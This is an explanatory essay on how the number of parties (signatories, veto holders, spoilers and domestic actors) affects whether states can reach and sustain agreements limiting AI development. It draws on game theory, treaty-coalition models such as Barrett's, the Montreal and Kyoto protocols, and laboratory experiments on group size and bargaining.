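# How the number of parties affects whether an AI agreement can be reached: two-party and many-party negotiation

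## Who counts as a party, and why the number might matter

In an international agreement to limit AI development, states accept restrictions on the advanced AI systems that companies and public bodies in their territory may build. Each state that the agreement binds is a party to it. Proposed restrictions range from a cap on the computation used to train a single model to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The designers of any such agreement have to decide whether it needs two signatures, five or a hundred.

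The AI agreements reached in 2026 varied in how many parties they involved. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported that an agreement on a worldwide body was signed in July. In November, the United States and eight other governments agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen the same month that humans must stay involved in major military AI decisions, but that neither side has explained how this will work. The Shenzhen understanding covers the use of AI in war and the nine-government accord covers supply chains, so neither caps AI development.

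Many people would count two parties, the United States and China. Hopes for any global approach to AI safety depend on cooperation between them, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting of the two countries' leaders. This means only that no deal works without both countries. Whether a deal between them alone would work depends on what one is counting.

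### Four counts

"The number of parties" can refer to four different numbers. The most obvious is the number of states that must sign because the deal is pointless without their restraint. The second is the number of veto holders, actors who can each stop the agreement from being made or taking effect by refusing. The third is the number of spoilers. A spoiler is an outsider, meaning a state or developer that the agreement does not bind, that can defeat the agreement's purpose by its own action. Most outsiders are not spoilers. Many are free riders, which benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves, and a treaty can survive many of them if they are too weak to build the dangerous system. The fourth is the number of firms, legislatures and agencies within each state whose consent or compliance the government needs to deliver what it promised.

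Suppose the United States and China draft a treaty that caps the size of training runs. Two states must sign it, but at least three actors can veto it: the Chinese government, the US president and the US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. If a company in a third country owns enough chips to train a model above the cap, it is a potential spoiler that the treaty doesn't bind. If five companies in each signatory country train models near the cap, ten companies must comply. The treaty therefore has two parties if we count signatories, at least three if we count veto holders, one if we count spoilers, and ten if we count the companies that must comply.

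Lowering one of these numbers can also raise the others. If the two governments bring the third country into the treaty, the spoilers fall from one to none, but the signatures rise to three and the vetoes to at least four, assuming the treaty takes effect only when all three have ratified it.

In Putnam's (1988) widely used model of how domestic actors affect international negotiations, each national leader plays a "two-level game". Negotiators bargain with their foreign counterparts towards a tentative agreement, and each leader's constituents then decide whether to ratify it. Putnam defines a side's win-set as all the agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home, so a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. If every state must ratify and the possible deals stay the same, adding a state can never widen the overlap and will often shrink it. Constituents can only accept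 or reject the text, because amending it in one state would reopen the talks with all the others.

Ratification in Putnam's sense includes more than a vote in parliament. It fails, for example, if labour unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. By the same reasoning, AI companies could defeat a treaty their government had signed if they shut out inspectors. The idea also applies outside democracies. Putnam notes that Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. So the lack of competitive elections for China's government doesn't by itself make China a single actor. Putnam also quotes a remark attributed to John Dunlop, a former US labour secretary, that a bilateral negotiation usually takes three agreements, "one across the table and one on each side of the table". By that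 count, a deal among five states takes six agreements and a deal among a hundred takes 101.

### The two-player dilemma and repetition

Much of the theory starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players. In the version told by Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the police hold two suspects in a major crime but can prove only a minor one. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both confess, both get a moderate one. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. ("Anarchy" in the title means that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises.)

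The same structure can describe two states deciding whether to restrain their AI development or race. The numbers below are illustrative. Each pair lists state A's result first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B restrains and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained.

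AI development may not be exactly a prisoner's dilemma. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman 2026) makes restraint depend on each side having enough confidence that the other is constrained too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even complete confidence would not help, because each player does better by racing even when its rival is certain to hold back. Confidence does help in Stag Hunt, where each player likes joint restraint best and defects only out of fear that the other will. Oye considers cooperation more likely in that game. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers a race by both to restraint by both, so no deal can benefit everyone, regardless of the number of parties. Oye endorses the advice to suspect Deadlock first whenever states fail to cooperate.

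Repetition can make cooperation possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two states face the table above every year and both follow tit-for-tat: restrain in the first year, then copy the other's last move. A state that races for one year gains 1 that year (4 instead of 3). Its rival races the next year in response, and if the first state has returned to restraint, it loses 3 (0 instead of 3). The state therefore gains nothing overall by cheating if it values next year's results at least a third as much as this year's. With these payoffs, the same threshold applies if it races permanently. This strategy is a form of reciprocity, and political scientists call the effect of later rounds on present choices the "shadow of the future".

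Reciprocity requires each state to be able to tell whether the other is cooperating and to respond accordingly. It is hard to tell when the definition of cheating is vague or the activity is hidden. Domestic factions can also obstruct a response. Oye observes that arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when the cancellation is a response to a rival's move.

The payoffs must also stay roughly stable from round to round, a condition Oye calls quite restrictive. Annual military budgets satisfy it fairly well, but a surprise attack that changes the balance of power does not. If one year of racing could give a state superintelligence and a decisive lead, its rival might have no later round in which to retaliate, and the situation would look much more like a single-round game. If the advantages of racing build up gradually, the comparison with military budgets is better.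 In such cases, Oye suggests slicing a large commitment into small steps, so that neither side has much to gain by cheating on any one.

### What changes with more players

Oye gives three reasons why cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows. He offers them as hypotheses, with historical examples but no formal proofs.

Gathering information and negotiating take more effort in a larger group. States have to recognise that they share an interest, work out what the others want, and agree on terms. Two states have one relationship, five have ten, and a hundred have 4,950 (the formula is n(n−1)/2), though states that work from a single draft at a conference avoid most of the pairwise bargaining. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which two governments managed to avoid war, with the crisis of 1914, in which it was far harder even to identify who mattered and what they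 wanted. The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of numbers, because the governments of 1962 also had nuclear weapons to fear.

A larger group is also more likely to include an unreliable state. Such a state might care little about the future, be too weak at home to carry out a policy of reciprocity, misread what others are doing, or lack minimal rationality. If each state independently had a 5% chance of being unreliable, a two-state deal would contain at least one such state about 10% of the time, a five-state deal 23%, and a twenty-state deal 64%. With a hundred states it would be nearly certain. The harm depends on which state is unreliable. One with a large stock of advanced chips could ruin a cap on training runs, but one with none would do little damage.

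The remaining difficulty is punishment. Tit-for-tat works between two players because retaliation hurts only the cheat. Oye considers a case with twenty prisoners, where a single confession can convict everyone. If the others respond by confessing in the next round, they hurt each other as well as the culprit, and cooperation may collapse. Suppose one of twenty parties to an AI treaty secretly trains a model above the cap, and the other nineteen respond by lifting the cap for themselves. They would end the treaty and punish one another along with the cheat. Knowing this, they may do nothing, which makes free riding attractive.

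Institutions can help with some of this. A common rulebook makes information easier to get, and collective enforcement lets members punish a single violator, for instance by cutting off its supply of chips while they keep to the cap themselves. Oye's example is CoCom, the committee through which NATO members and Japan restricted exports of militarily useful technology to the Soviet Union. Its agreed list of prohibited goods made clear what counted as cheating, so nobody had to retaliate over items that were not on it. But states need a good deal of cooperation to build and run such an institution.

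Another argument is that having more players increases the temptation to defect. Dasdan (2026) sets it out in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, in a review of earlier work on games with many players. It applies when the defector's gain and the total harm stay the same however many players there are, and each of the N players bears only about 1/N of the harm. Suppose defecting brings a gain of 3 and does total harm of 10. With two players, the defector bears 5 of that harm and loses 2 overall. With five, the defector bears 2 and comes out ahead by 1. With twenty, the defector bears 0.5 and comes out ahead by 2.5.

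This argument depends heavily, however, on the assumption that players divide the harm among themselves, which may hold for some economic damage. A catastrophe that hit every country in full would harm the defector as much in a group of a hundred as in a pair, so the temptation to defect would not grow with N. The argument is therefore weakest for the risks that motivate the strictest proposals, at least if governments believe in those risks.

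### The price of a smaller group

If having more parties makes agreement harder, the natural remedy is to include fewer. Oye thinks this can work but warns that it usually reduces the gains. For example, countries are more likely to cooperate on free trade within a region than across the world, but the benefits are smaller.

A small deal also tends to leave third parties worse off, and they may then try to undermine it or, in better cases, to widen it. Oye's example is the 1930s, when governments turned to exclusive trading arrangements. As its market share shrank, Britain sought preferential access to its empire and worked to undermine preferential agreements between other countries. The United States also lost market share and discriminated between partners, but it moved towards more open trade to win export markets. China is an obvious third party to the nine-government accord of November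 2026, and Oye's argument doesn't settle whether it would try to undermine the accord or widen it.

Some problems cannot be solved by a smaller group. A government can end part of a trade war by offering market access to one country and withholding it from the rest, but an embargo on a critical technology can fail if a single supplier gives the target what it needs. A limit on dangerous AI is like the embargo, because it is meant to keep anyone from building the system, and one capable outsider could still build it. The founders of such a deal can leave out free riders, but they have to include every spoiler or find another way to stop it.

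### Reaching a deal and keeping it

Agreeing on a deal and keeping to it are separate problems that are easily confused. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) modelled them as linked stages in which states first bargain over which deal to adopt, then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma over whether to honour it. Bargaining is hard because there is usually more than one possible self-enforcing agreement, meaning one that each party prefers to keep with no higher authority to compel it. The parties would all take any of these over no deal, but they rank them differently. For example, a cap on training runs could be set at many levels, and a state whose companies are ahead may prefer a different level from a state whose companies are catching up.

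Fearon found that the shadow of the future makes a deal easier to enforce but can delay agreement. The more states care about later rounds, the more they fear retaliation if they break the deal. But the terms of a lasting deal also matter for a long time, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones.

Extra parties can make an agreement harder to reach, by complicating the talks, or harder to keep, by weakening the punishment for cheating. A group small enough to agree quickly may still be too large to keep its agreement. Game theorists usually solve a two-stage game from its end, because what states will accept in the talks depends on what they expect to last afterwards. Keeping an agreement therefore comes first here, starting with the economist Scott Barrett's model of how many states can sustain a treaty. Reaching one involves other considerations, including relative gains,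 meaning how much a state gains compared with its rivals rather than how much it gains overall.

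## How many states can hold an agreement together

Game theorists have proved that any number of players can sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future, but many political scientists believe that only small groups of states can do so. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) tried to reconcile the two views and derived a formula for the largest group that can sustain cooperation.

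Folk theorems, so called because the idea was widely known among game theorists before anyone published it, concern games that the same players repeat indefinitely. If the players are patient enough, repetition can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself if all the others worked against it. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) credits a key version to Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, who assumed that every player sees exactly what the others did.

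Under Grim, a strategy that works for any number of players, everyone cooperates until someone defects, and then everyone defects forever. In theory, two hundred states could use it to uphold a cap on AI training, but the theorems are equally consistent with nobody ever cooperating. Barrett complains that a single round of the prisoner's dilemma cannot explain why states ever cooperate, and that the repeated game cannot explain why they sometimes don't.

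Cooperation looks harder to sustain in large groups when players cannot observe each other perfectly. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) covers games in which players see only a noisy signal of the last round. With many players, one player's choice often changes that signal so little that nobody can tell cheating from noise, so there is little reason to expect the cooperation that the folk theorems allow. Total world sales of AI chips would be a signal of this kind, whereas inspections of individual data centres would show what a particular state was doing. Whether a large treaty holds therefore depends on how states monitor it as well as on how many join.

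### Punishments that states would carry out

Barrett's explanation doesn't rely on noise. The states in his model see everything and are almost perfectly patient, and large groups can still fail. Each state either cooperates or defects, and z is the number that cooperate:

- A state that defects receives bz.
- A state that cooperates receives −c + dz.

Here c is the cost of cooperating, b is the benefit that each cooperating state gives to a defector, and d is the benefit it gives to every cooperator, including itself. Barrett assumes that c > d ≥ b > 0, that a state always does better by defecting, and that each additional cooperator raises the group's total payoff. These conditions make the game an N-player prisoner's dilemma. All the states are identical, and nobody can shut a state out of the benefits of others' cooperation.

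Suppose b and d are both 3 and c is 4. Under an AI cap, each state that complied would make every state, including itself, safer by 3 units, but would give up 4 units to do so. A state that complied alone would lose 1 unit overall. If three states complied, each would gain 5, but any one of them would gain 6 by cheating while the other two complied.

Suppose that two states with these payoffs agree to play Grim, and one of them defects by mistake. Grim then requires both to defect forever, which gives each of them 0. If they forgave the mistake and started again, they would each receive 2 in every round. Diplomats can always meet and reopen a deal, so the two states would probably forgive the mistake, and a state that expects forgiveness has little to fear from cheating. Barrett therefore adds a condition, which he calls collective rationality, that the states responsible for a punishment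 must not prefer, as a group, to call it off.

A milder strategy called Getting-Even can meet this condition. A state cooperates unless it has defected less often than another player has. After a single defection, the offender has to cooperate for one round while everyone else defects, and then full cooperation resumes. In the punishment round only one state cooperates, so z is 1 and each punisher receives b. If the punishers forgave the offender at once, all N states would cooperate and each would receive −c + dN. They will carry out the punishment only if it pays them at least as much as forgiveness:

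b ≥ −c + dN, which rearranges to **N ≤ (b + c)/d**.

With b = d = 3 and c = 4, the limit is 7/3, so at most two states can sustain full cooperation. With two states, the lone punisher gets 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving, so it punishes. With three states, each of the two punishers gets 3 by punishing and 5 by forgiving, so both forgive and the threat of punishment fails.

The limit varies widely with the payoffs. With b = 2, d = 3 and c = 10, it is four states. Those payoffs produce a prisoner's dilemma only in groups of six or seven, so no group to which the model applies can cooperate fully. In a group of six, for example, states would get 2 each by punishing and 8 each by forgiving. But with b = d = 1 and c = 149, 150 states can cooperate fully.

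The 150 states in the last example can sustain full cooperation, but they gain little from it. Each gives up 149 and receives 150, so it gains 1, and the whole world gains 150. If the same states had the first set of payoffs, each would gain 446 from full cooperation and the world would gain 66,900. That agreement would fail, because no state would give up 446 for a round to punish a cheat. In general, the limit requires a state's net gain from full cooperation to be no larger than b, the benefit a defector gets from one other state's cooperation. Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's states can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small.

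Barrett finds that having a few states punish on behalf of the rest doesn't help. States that kept cooperating during the punishment would lose from the others' defection and would want the punishment to end. Even if the punishers could compensate one another, they would do best if either all of them punished or none did. But the only way to punish in the model is to stop cooperating, which hurts everyone. Barrett accepts that trade sanctions, which fall mainly on the violator, can make more cooperation possible.

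### Signing and staying out

A state can escape a treaty's burdens by cheating on it or by never joining. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign, for reasons that have little to do with sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because states avoid demanding treaties. Barrett grants the Chayeses' premise and builds a second model in which every signatory complies. States first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together whether to cooperate, while the other states choose individually.

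The table gives the results for five states with the first set of payoffs (b = d = 3, c = 4).

| Number of signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 44 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 55 |

Two states sign and three stay out. If one signatory left, the other would stop cooperating, because a lone cooperator gets −1. The state that left would then see its payoff fall from 2 to 0. A third state has no reason to join, because it gets 6 outside and would get 5 inside. The five states get 22 in total, compared with 55 if they all signed. More generally, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number above c/d, which is the smallest group whose members gain from cooperating.

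Every state would rather be an outsider, because outsiders earn three times as much as signatories. If the states decide one after another, the first three refuse and the last two have to sign. A government that expects to benefit from other countries' AI restrictions therefore has a reason to announce early that it won't take part.

When b = d, perfect compliance does not increase the size of the largest group that can cooperate fully. The worst a party can do by cheating is to act as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep it in the treaty is also strong enough to make it comply. Barrett infers that free riding may be a greater problem than cheating, but this depends on his assumption that all actions are public. A state might be able to train a model in secret, even though it cannot leave a treaty in secret, so a threat that deters open withdrawal may not deter hidden cheating.

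A minimum participation rule, which delays a treaty's effect until enough states have ratified it, is credible only if the remaining states would rather have no treaty than go ahead without those that refuse. If the five states required all five signatures, each would seem to face a choice between 11 and 0. But if one refused, the other four would get 0 by sticking to the rule and 8 each by dropping it, so they would drop it. The state that refused, having foreseen this, would get 12 rather than 11.

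### Ozone and climate

Nearly every country is a party to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Barrett argues that this fits his model because the gains from cooperation were small, although the world gains a great deal from an intact ozone layer. A ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. Such countries are not strictly in a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state acting alone loses. Montreal therefore shows that a nearly universal treaty is possible when the major states want to act anyway, but it is a weak test of the formula.

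Two problems remained that did need cooperation. Poorer countries had less reason to ban the chemicals, and Barrett notes that bringing them in required side payments. Production could also move to countries outside the treaty. The protocol restricted trade between parties and outsiders, and Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring free riders and helping to enforce compliance. This threat is easier to believe than a threat to abandon the treaty, because parties that refuse to trade with an outsider lose some business but don't have to damage the ozone layer.

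Delegates hoped to repeat this success with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions. Kyoto resembled Montreal in several ways, but as Barrett points out, it had no mechanism for deterring free riders. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. Cutting emissions was also expensive for a country acting alone, while the gains from worldwide cuts could be large. Barrett's model predicts that treaties achieve least under these conditions. Because the two treaties differed in both their payoffs and their trade measures, we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered more.

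Both treaties had minimum participation rules. Montreal needed eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. Kyoto needed 55, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States declined to ratify, the other industrialised countries could not reach 55% without Russia, so Russia could block the treaty from taking effect until it ratified in 2004. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives the same power to each of 44 named states. Barrett observes that most treaties attract more parties than their rules require. He suggests that the rules usually help states to coordinate their entry and do little to deter free riding.

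### Later models of coalitions

Economists have spent three decades looking for ways to make larger agreements hold. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. The first models of climate agreements, including one of Barrett's, predicted that only two or three countries would typically join. In 2006 Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis put the maximum at four, however many countries there are. They used the common assumption that benefits and damage are quadratic, which means each extra unit of emissions brings a country a little less benefit and does a little more damage than the one before. Models with unequal countries can produce larger agreements, but only by adding countries that contribute little to solving the problem.

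How many countries an agreement can hold depends heavily on what the remaining members do when one leaves. In the models that predict small agreements, they adjust their policies and carry on, so the leaver keeps most of the benefits without the costs. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed instead that a single departure would break up the whole agreement. Then no country gains by leaving, and an agreement among all countries can last. For AI, the right assumption may depend on who leaves. A treaty would probably survive the exit of a country with no advanced chips, but not that of the United States or China. If so, the two largest AI powers have less opportunity to free ride than Barrett's identical states do.

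Grabisch and colleagues also built a model in which countries join or leave one at a time. In their numerical example, pollution harms three of the four countries and leaves the fourth unaffected. If there is no penalty for leaving, the process always ends with an agreement between two of the three. An agreement among all four can last if the penalty, such as lost reputation, is at least 1.424, which is what the unaffected country would otherwise gain by quitting. But the penalty doesn't attract new members, and the process reaches the four-country agreement only if the unaffected country joins first, which has a probability of about 0.19. Otherwise two countries form a pair and no third country wants to join them. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries should choose the path to the larger agreement, since it leaves three of them better off and the fourth no worse off.

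Heitzig (2026) reached a more hopeful result in *Does the grand coalition form?*. In this model, blocs that have already signed agreements can sign further agreements with one another, and members can make side payments of any size. Heitzig proved that once the players reach an agreement covering everyone, it will last, regardless of how much they care about the future. This holds even if a single member can cancel the agreement, because cancellation ends it for everybody, and a player who would gain from that would not have signed.

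The number of players matters more for whether they reach the full agreement. Three players always reach it. Larger groups reach it if they are impatient enough, or if the stakes in dividing the gains are smaller than each player's share of those gains. Otherwise, Heitzig could not rule out that players form and dissolve smaller agreements forever. One such cycle, among four players, appeared under an earlier, weaker definition of which moves are worth making. Without the assumption of unlimited side payments, the full agreement would still last, but players would be much less assured of reaching it.

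### When a single developer could cause all the harm

In Barrett's payoffs, each additional state that cooperates adds the same benefit. Some AI risks may work roughly this way. If every developer of a dangerous system had a separate 2% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 9.6% with five developers and about 7.8% with four. Restraint by any one of them would help everyone a little, and each would be tempted to leave it to the others.

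Some people who want a ban on superintelligence argue that a single developer anywhere could cause the whole catastrophe. If they are right, there is no benefit when four out of five capable states hold back, unless the fifth does too. Suppose that avoiding the catastrophe is worth B to each state and that each gives up c by holding back. A state gets B − c if every capable state holds back, −c if it holds back while another builds, and 0 if it builds. If all the others hold back, it does best to hold back too, provided that B is greater than c.

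This is a many-player version of Stag Hunt, and Barrett's limit doesn't apply to it. If one capable state refused to take part, the others would have no reason to keep restraining themselves, so their threat to stop would be credible. The refuser would then get 0 instead of B − c. No capable state can free ride, whether there are two of them or fifty, because the deal fails if any one of them refuses. A larger B also makes the agreement easier to sustain, which is the opposite of Barrett's conclusion about large gains.

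The number of states still matters because each state has to trust all the others. Suppose B is 100, c is 10, and each state thinks that every other capable state will independently hold back with the same probability. With two capable states, restraint is worthwhile if that probability is above 10%. The threshold rises to 56% with five states, 89% with twenty, and 98% with a hundred. A minimum participation rule that named every capable state would help, because no state would have to hold back until the others had committed, but it would also give each of them a veto.

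The reasoning changes if some governments don't believe in the danger, or expect to control the system and win a decisive advantage. A government that expects a prize larger than B − c will build no matter how many others hold back. Barrett's method of punishment would also be useless against it, because punishers in his model respond to defection by defecting themselves, which here would mean building the system they fear. The offender also couldn't make amends in a later round if the catastrophe had already happened. The other states would need to detect the project before it was finished and stop it by some other means.

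### Group size in the laboratory

In experiments, researchers can change the size of a group while keeping everything else fixed. Some of the most relevant experiments study cartels. In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms earn the most if they all limit output, but each can gain by producing more. States that want to restrain an arms race face much the same problem.

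Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran markets of this kind with two, three, four and five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce as much as theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and groups of four or five never colluded. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several later experiments that also found more collusion with fewer firms when players could not communicate or could not punish one another.

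In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) tested whether larger groups can cooperate if they have more time. They kept the same players together for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, in six markets with two firms and six with four. Three of the two-firm markets sustained the most profitable joint output, a total of 49.5 units, but none of the four-firm markets did so permanently. In the last 400 rounds, the four-firm markets produced about 89 units on average, more than the 79 that theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate. In an earlier experiment by Daniel Friedman and colleagues, groups of three as well as pairs became collusive over 1,200 rounds, so three firms can sometimes collude if they have enough time.

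Pairs seem to do better because they can use reciprocity. Orzen (2007), in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies*, studied a market in which theory predicts higher prices with more firms. Prices followed the theory when players met new rivals at random. When rivals stayed the same, pairs charged substantially more than they did with random rivals, while groups of four charged about the same, and by the end pairs charged more than groups of four. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* gives the same explanation as Oye, that retaliation in a group of three or more also hurts the players who cooperated.

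Group size also affects cooperation in games that people play only once, so reciprocity cannot fully explain its effect. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2015) had American online workers play two such games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, a player could give up 10 cents to give the other players 30 cents to share. About 41% of people cooperated in groups of two and 26% in groups of eleven. In the second, a public goods game, players chose how much of 10 cents to put into a common pool, and each player received half of the total. The average contribution rose from 3.9 cents in groups of four to 6.9 cents in groups of forty.

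In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative act produced a total benefit of 30 cents, however many people shared it. In the public goods game, each contribution gave every member the full benefit, so the total benefit was ten times as large in a group of forty as in a group of four. Barcelo and Capraro suggest that group size by itself reduces cooperation, but that benefits that grow with the group can outweigh this effect. A treaty that lowers the risk of a worldwide catastrophe looks more like their public goods game, because protecting one country doesn't reduce the protection available to others.

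In other experiments, cooperation did not steadily rise or fall with group size. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) found the most cooperation in groups of intermediate size when the benefits of contributing rose quickly and then leveled off. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* compared groups of 4, 20 and 40 in a game where the temptation to keep one's money grew with the group. Groups of 20 cooperated less than groups of 4, but groups of 40 did not. Researchers have debated the effect of group size since the 1960s, and according to *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* they have not reached a consensus.

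Group size may also matter less than whether the players can talk. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested when it helps to let players pay to fine one another, a punishment that falls only on the offender. They varied 14 features of the public goods game together, with 7,100 participants, 360 sets of conditions and groups of 2 to 20. Fines raised average contributions from 73% to 80% in the first wave, but they also cost money, and the net effect on a group's welfare ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain. Communication was the best predictor of whether punishment would help, more than three times as important as the next feature. Group size was not among the features that Alsobay and colleagues singled out.

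Governments can talk to each other, but the firms in most of the market experiments could not, so those experiments may exaggerate how hard it is for four or five states to restrain themselves. The participants also played for small sums, didn't have to satisfy a parliament, and had no rival to fear after the session ended.

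## Bargaining among rivals: when a third party hurts and when it helps

Each state considering an AI agreement knows better than the others what the deal is worth to it. Suppose several states are negotiating a cap on training runs. Each would lose 0.4 by complying, and each privately values the resulting safety at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. A state accepts if its value is above 0.4, which has a probability of 0.6. If every state has a veto, the probability of an agreement is 0.36 with two states, 0.08 with five and 0.006 with ten.

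The cap is still worth having on average, because the mean value of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.4. With more states, high and low values tend to cancel out, so the total benefit becomes more likely to exceed the total cost even as unanimous acceptance becomes less likely.

One remedy is for the states that gain most to compensate those that would lose. According to the Coase theorem, parties that can bargain without cost will reach the efficient outcome. This works if the states know each other's values, but compensation helps much less when those values are secret, as the table shows for the same example.

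| Number of states | Chance that total benefit exceeds total cost | Chance of a deal without side payments | Chance of a deal with the best possible side payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 68.0% | 36.0% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 7.8% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% |

The last column assumes that the payments balance and that no state expects to lose by taking part. A state that values the cap at 0.9 could afford to compensate others, but it would pay less if it claimed a value of 0.5. To remove the incentive to lie, the scheme has to let the state keep much of its gain, which leaves less money for the losers. The deal can then go ahead only if the states' values average at least 0.55 with two states, 0.64 with five and 0.67 with ten. In a large group the average is rarely far from 0.5, so the deal almost never happens.

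### Secret values and vetoes

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that under very mild conditions, when everyone in a group must agree to a change, the probability that the group approves a change worth making falls to zero as the group grows. Each member privately knows what the change is worth to them, which may be less than nothing, and the members' values are independent of one another. Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which the probability falls to zero even though everybody knows that the change is worth making.

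In *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, Lehrer and Neeman (2000) explain why side payments fail. Members who gain from a change have a reason to understate their gains, and those who lose have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Their only reason to be honest is that a lie might prevent a deal they want. That risk is large in a pair, but in a group of a hundred, one member's report hardly affects the outcome, so little discourages lying. Lehrer and Neeman proved that as the group grows, both the decision and the payments approach fixed values that don't depend on what anyone reports. Fixed payments can't be targeted at the losers, who then veto the change.

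Lehrer and Neeman's most striking example comes from American oil fields. Owners with wells above the same reservoir waste oil and money by racing to pump it, and they could earn more together by running the field as a single unit. Lehrer and Neeman cite Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins, who reported that as late as 1975 as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were not fully unified, even though oil had been discovered in America more than a century earlier and people generally agreed that unified fields were more efficient. The case fits the theory, but some owners may have been holding out for a larger share, which is a different problem.

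How far the theorem applies to AI depends on whether states' values are independent. If they are correlated, negotiators can check one report against another. In the extreme case, where all members value a change at 1 or all value it at −1, a rule that penalises disagreement can get everyone to report honestly. The value of an AI cap depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which is the same for every state. But governments may read the evidence differently, and the value also depends on things they keep private, such as how close their own companies are to a breakthrough.

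Lehrer and Neeman also assume a procedure that treats all members alike, because they think tracking how each member relates to every other would take too much effort in a large group. A handful of governments with intelligence services could probably do it, so the result that large groups always fail is a better guide to a conference of a hundred states than to talks among five.

### Holding out for more

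In these results, a state vetoes only a deal that would leave it worse off. But a state may also reject a deal that benefits it because it hopes for a better one, even if no state has private information. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) modelled such holdouts in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*. Three or more players divide a fixed gain that is worth less to them with each round of delay. At the start of a round, each player can publicly vow to reject any share below some threshold. Each vow then has a chance of failing, which frees the player to accept less. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, and the others vote.

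A government can make a vow like this by announcing its demand publicly, so that backing down would be embarrassing, or by sending delegates authorized to accept only certain terms. Miettinen and Vanberg take both methods from the economist Thomas Schelling. Putnam added that leaders can rally support at home for their position, though this may make it harder to ratify a compromise later.

If the deal needs every player's vote, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay. An equilibrium without delay exists only if vows are likely enough to hold and the group is small enough, and delay gets worse as the group grows. If the deal can pass with one player opposed, there is no delay.

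Holding out for a larger share is riskier when an agreement needs two votes instead of three. Suppose three states are dividing a gain of 90 and each vows to reject anything below 40. If all three must agree, the talks stall until someone backs down, because the demands add up to 120. If two votes are enough, the state making the proposal needs only one partner and will choose the one that demands less. A state that demands 40 may then lose its place to one that asks for 30.

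Both kinds of holdout are familiar in diplomacy. Miettinen and Vanberg note that the World Trade Organization missed a deadline in December 2002 because one member prevented consensus. They also mention public statements that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made before Finland and Sweden's potential bid to join NATO. Observers interpreted these statements as an attempt to extract concessions from the United States and other members.

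A treaty doesn't normally bind a state that rejects it, so in AI talks a rule of "all but one" means a deal without the state that refused. In the example at the start of this section, requiring four of the five states to accept, instead of all five, raises the probability of a deal from 8% to 34%, and requiring three raises it to 68%. With ten states, the probability is 4.6% if nine must accept and 63% if six must. These figures assume that the cap is worth just as much to the states that join when others stay out.

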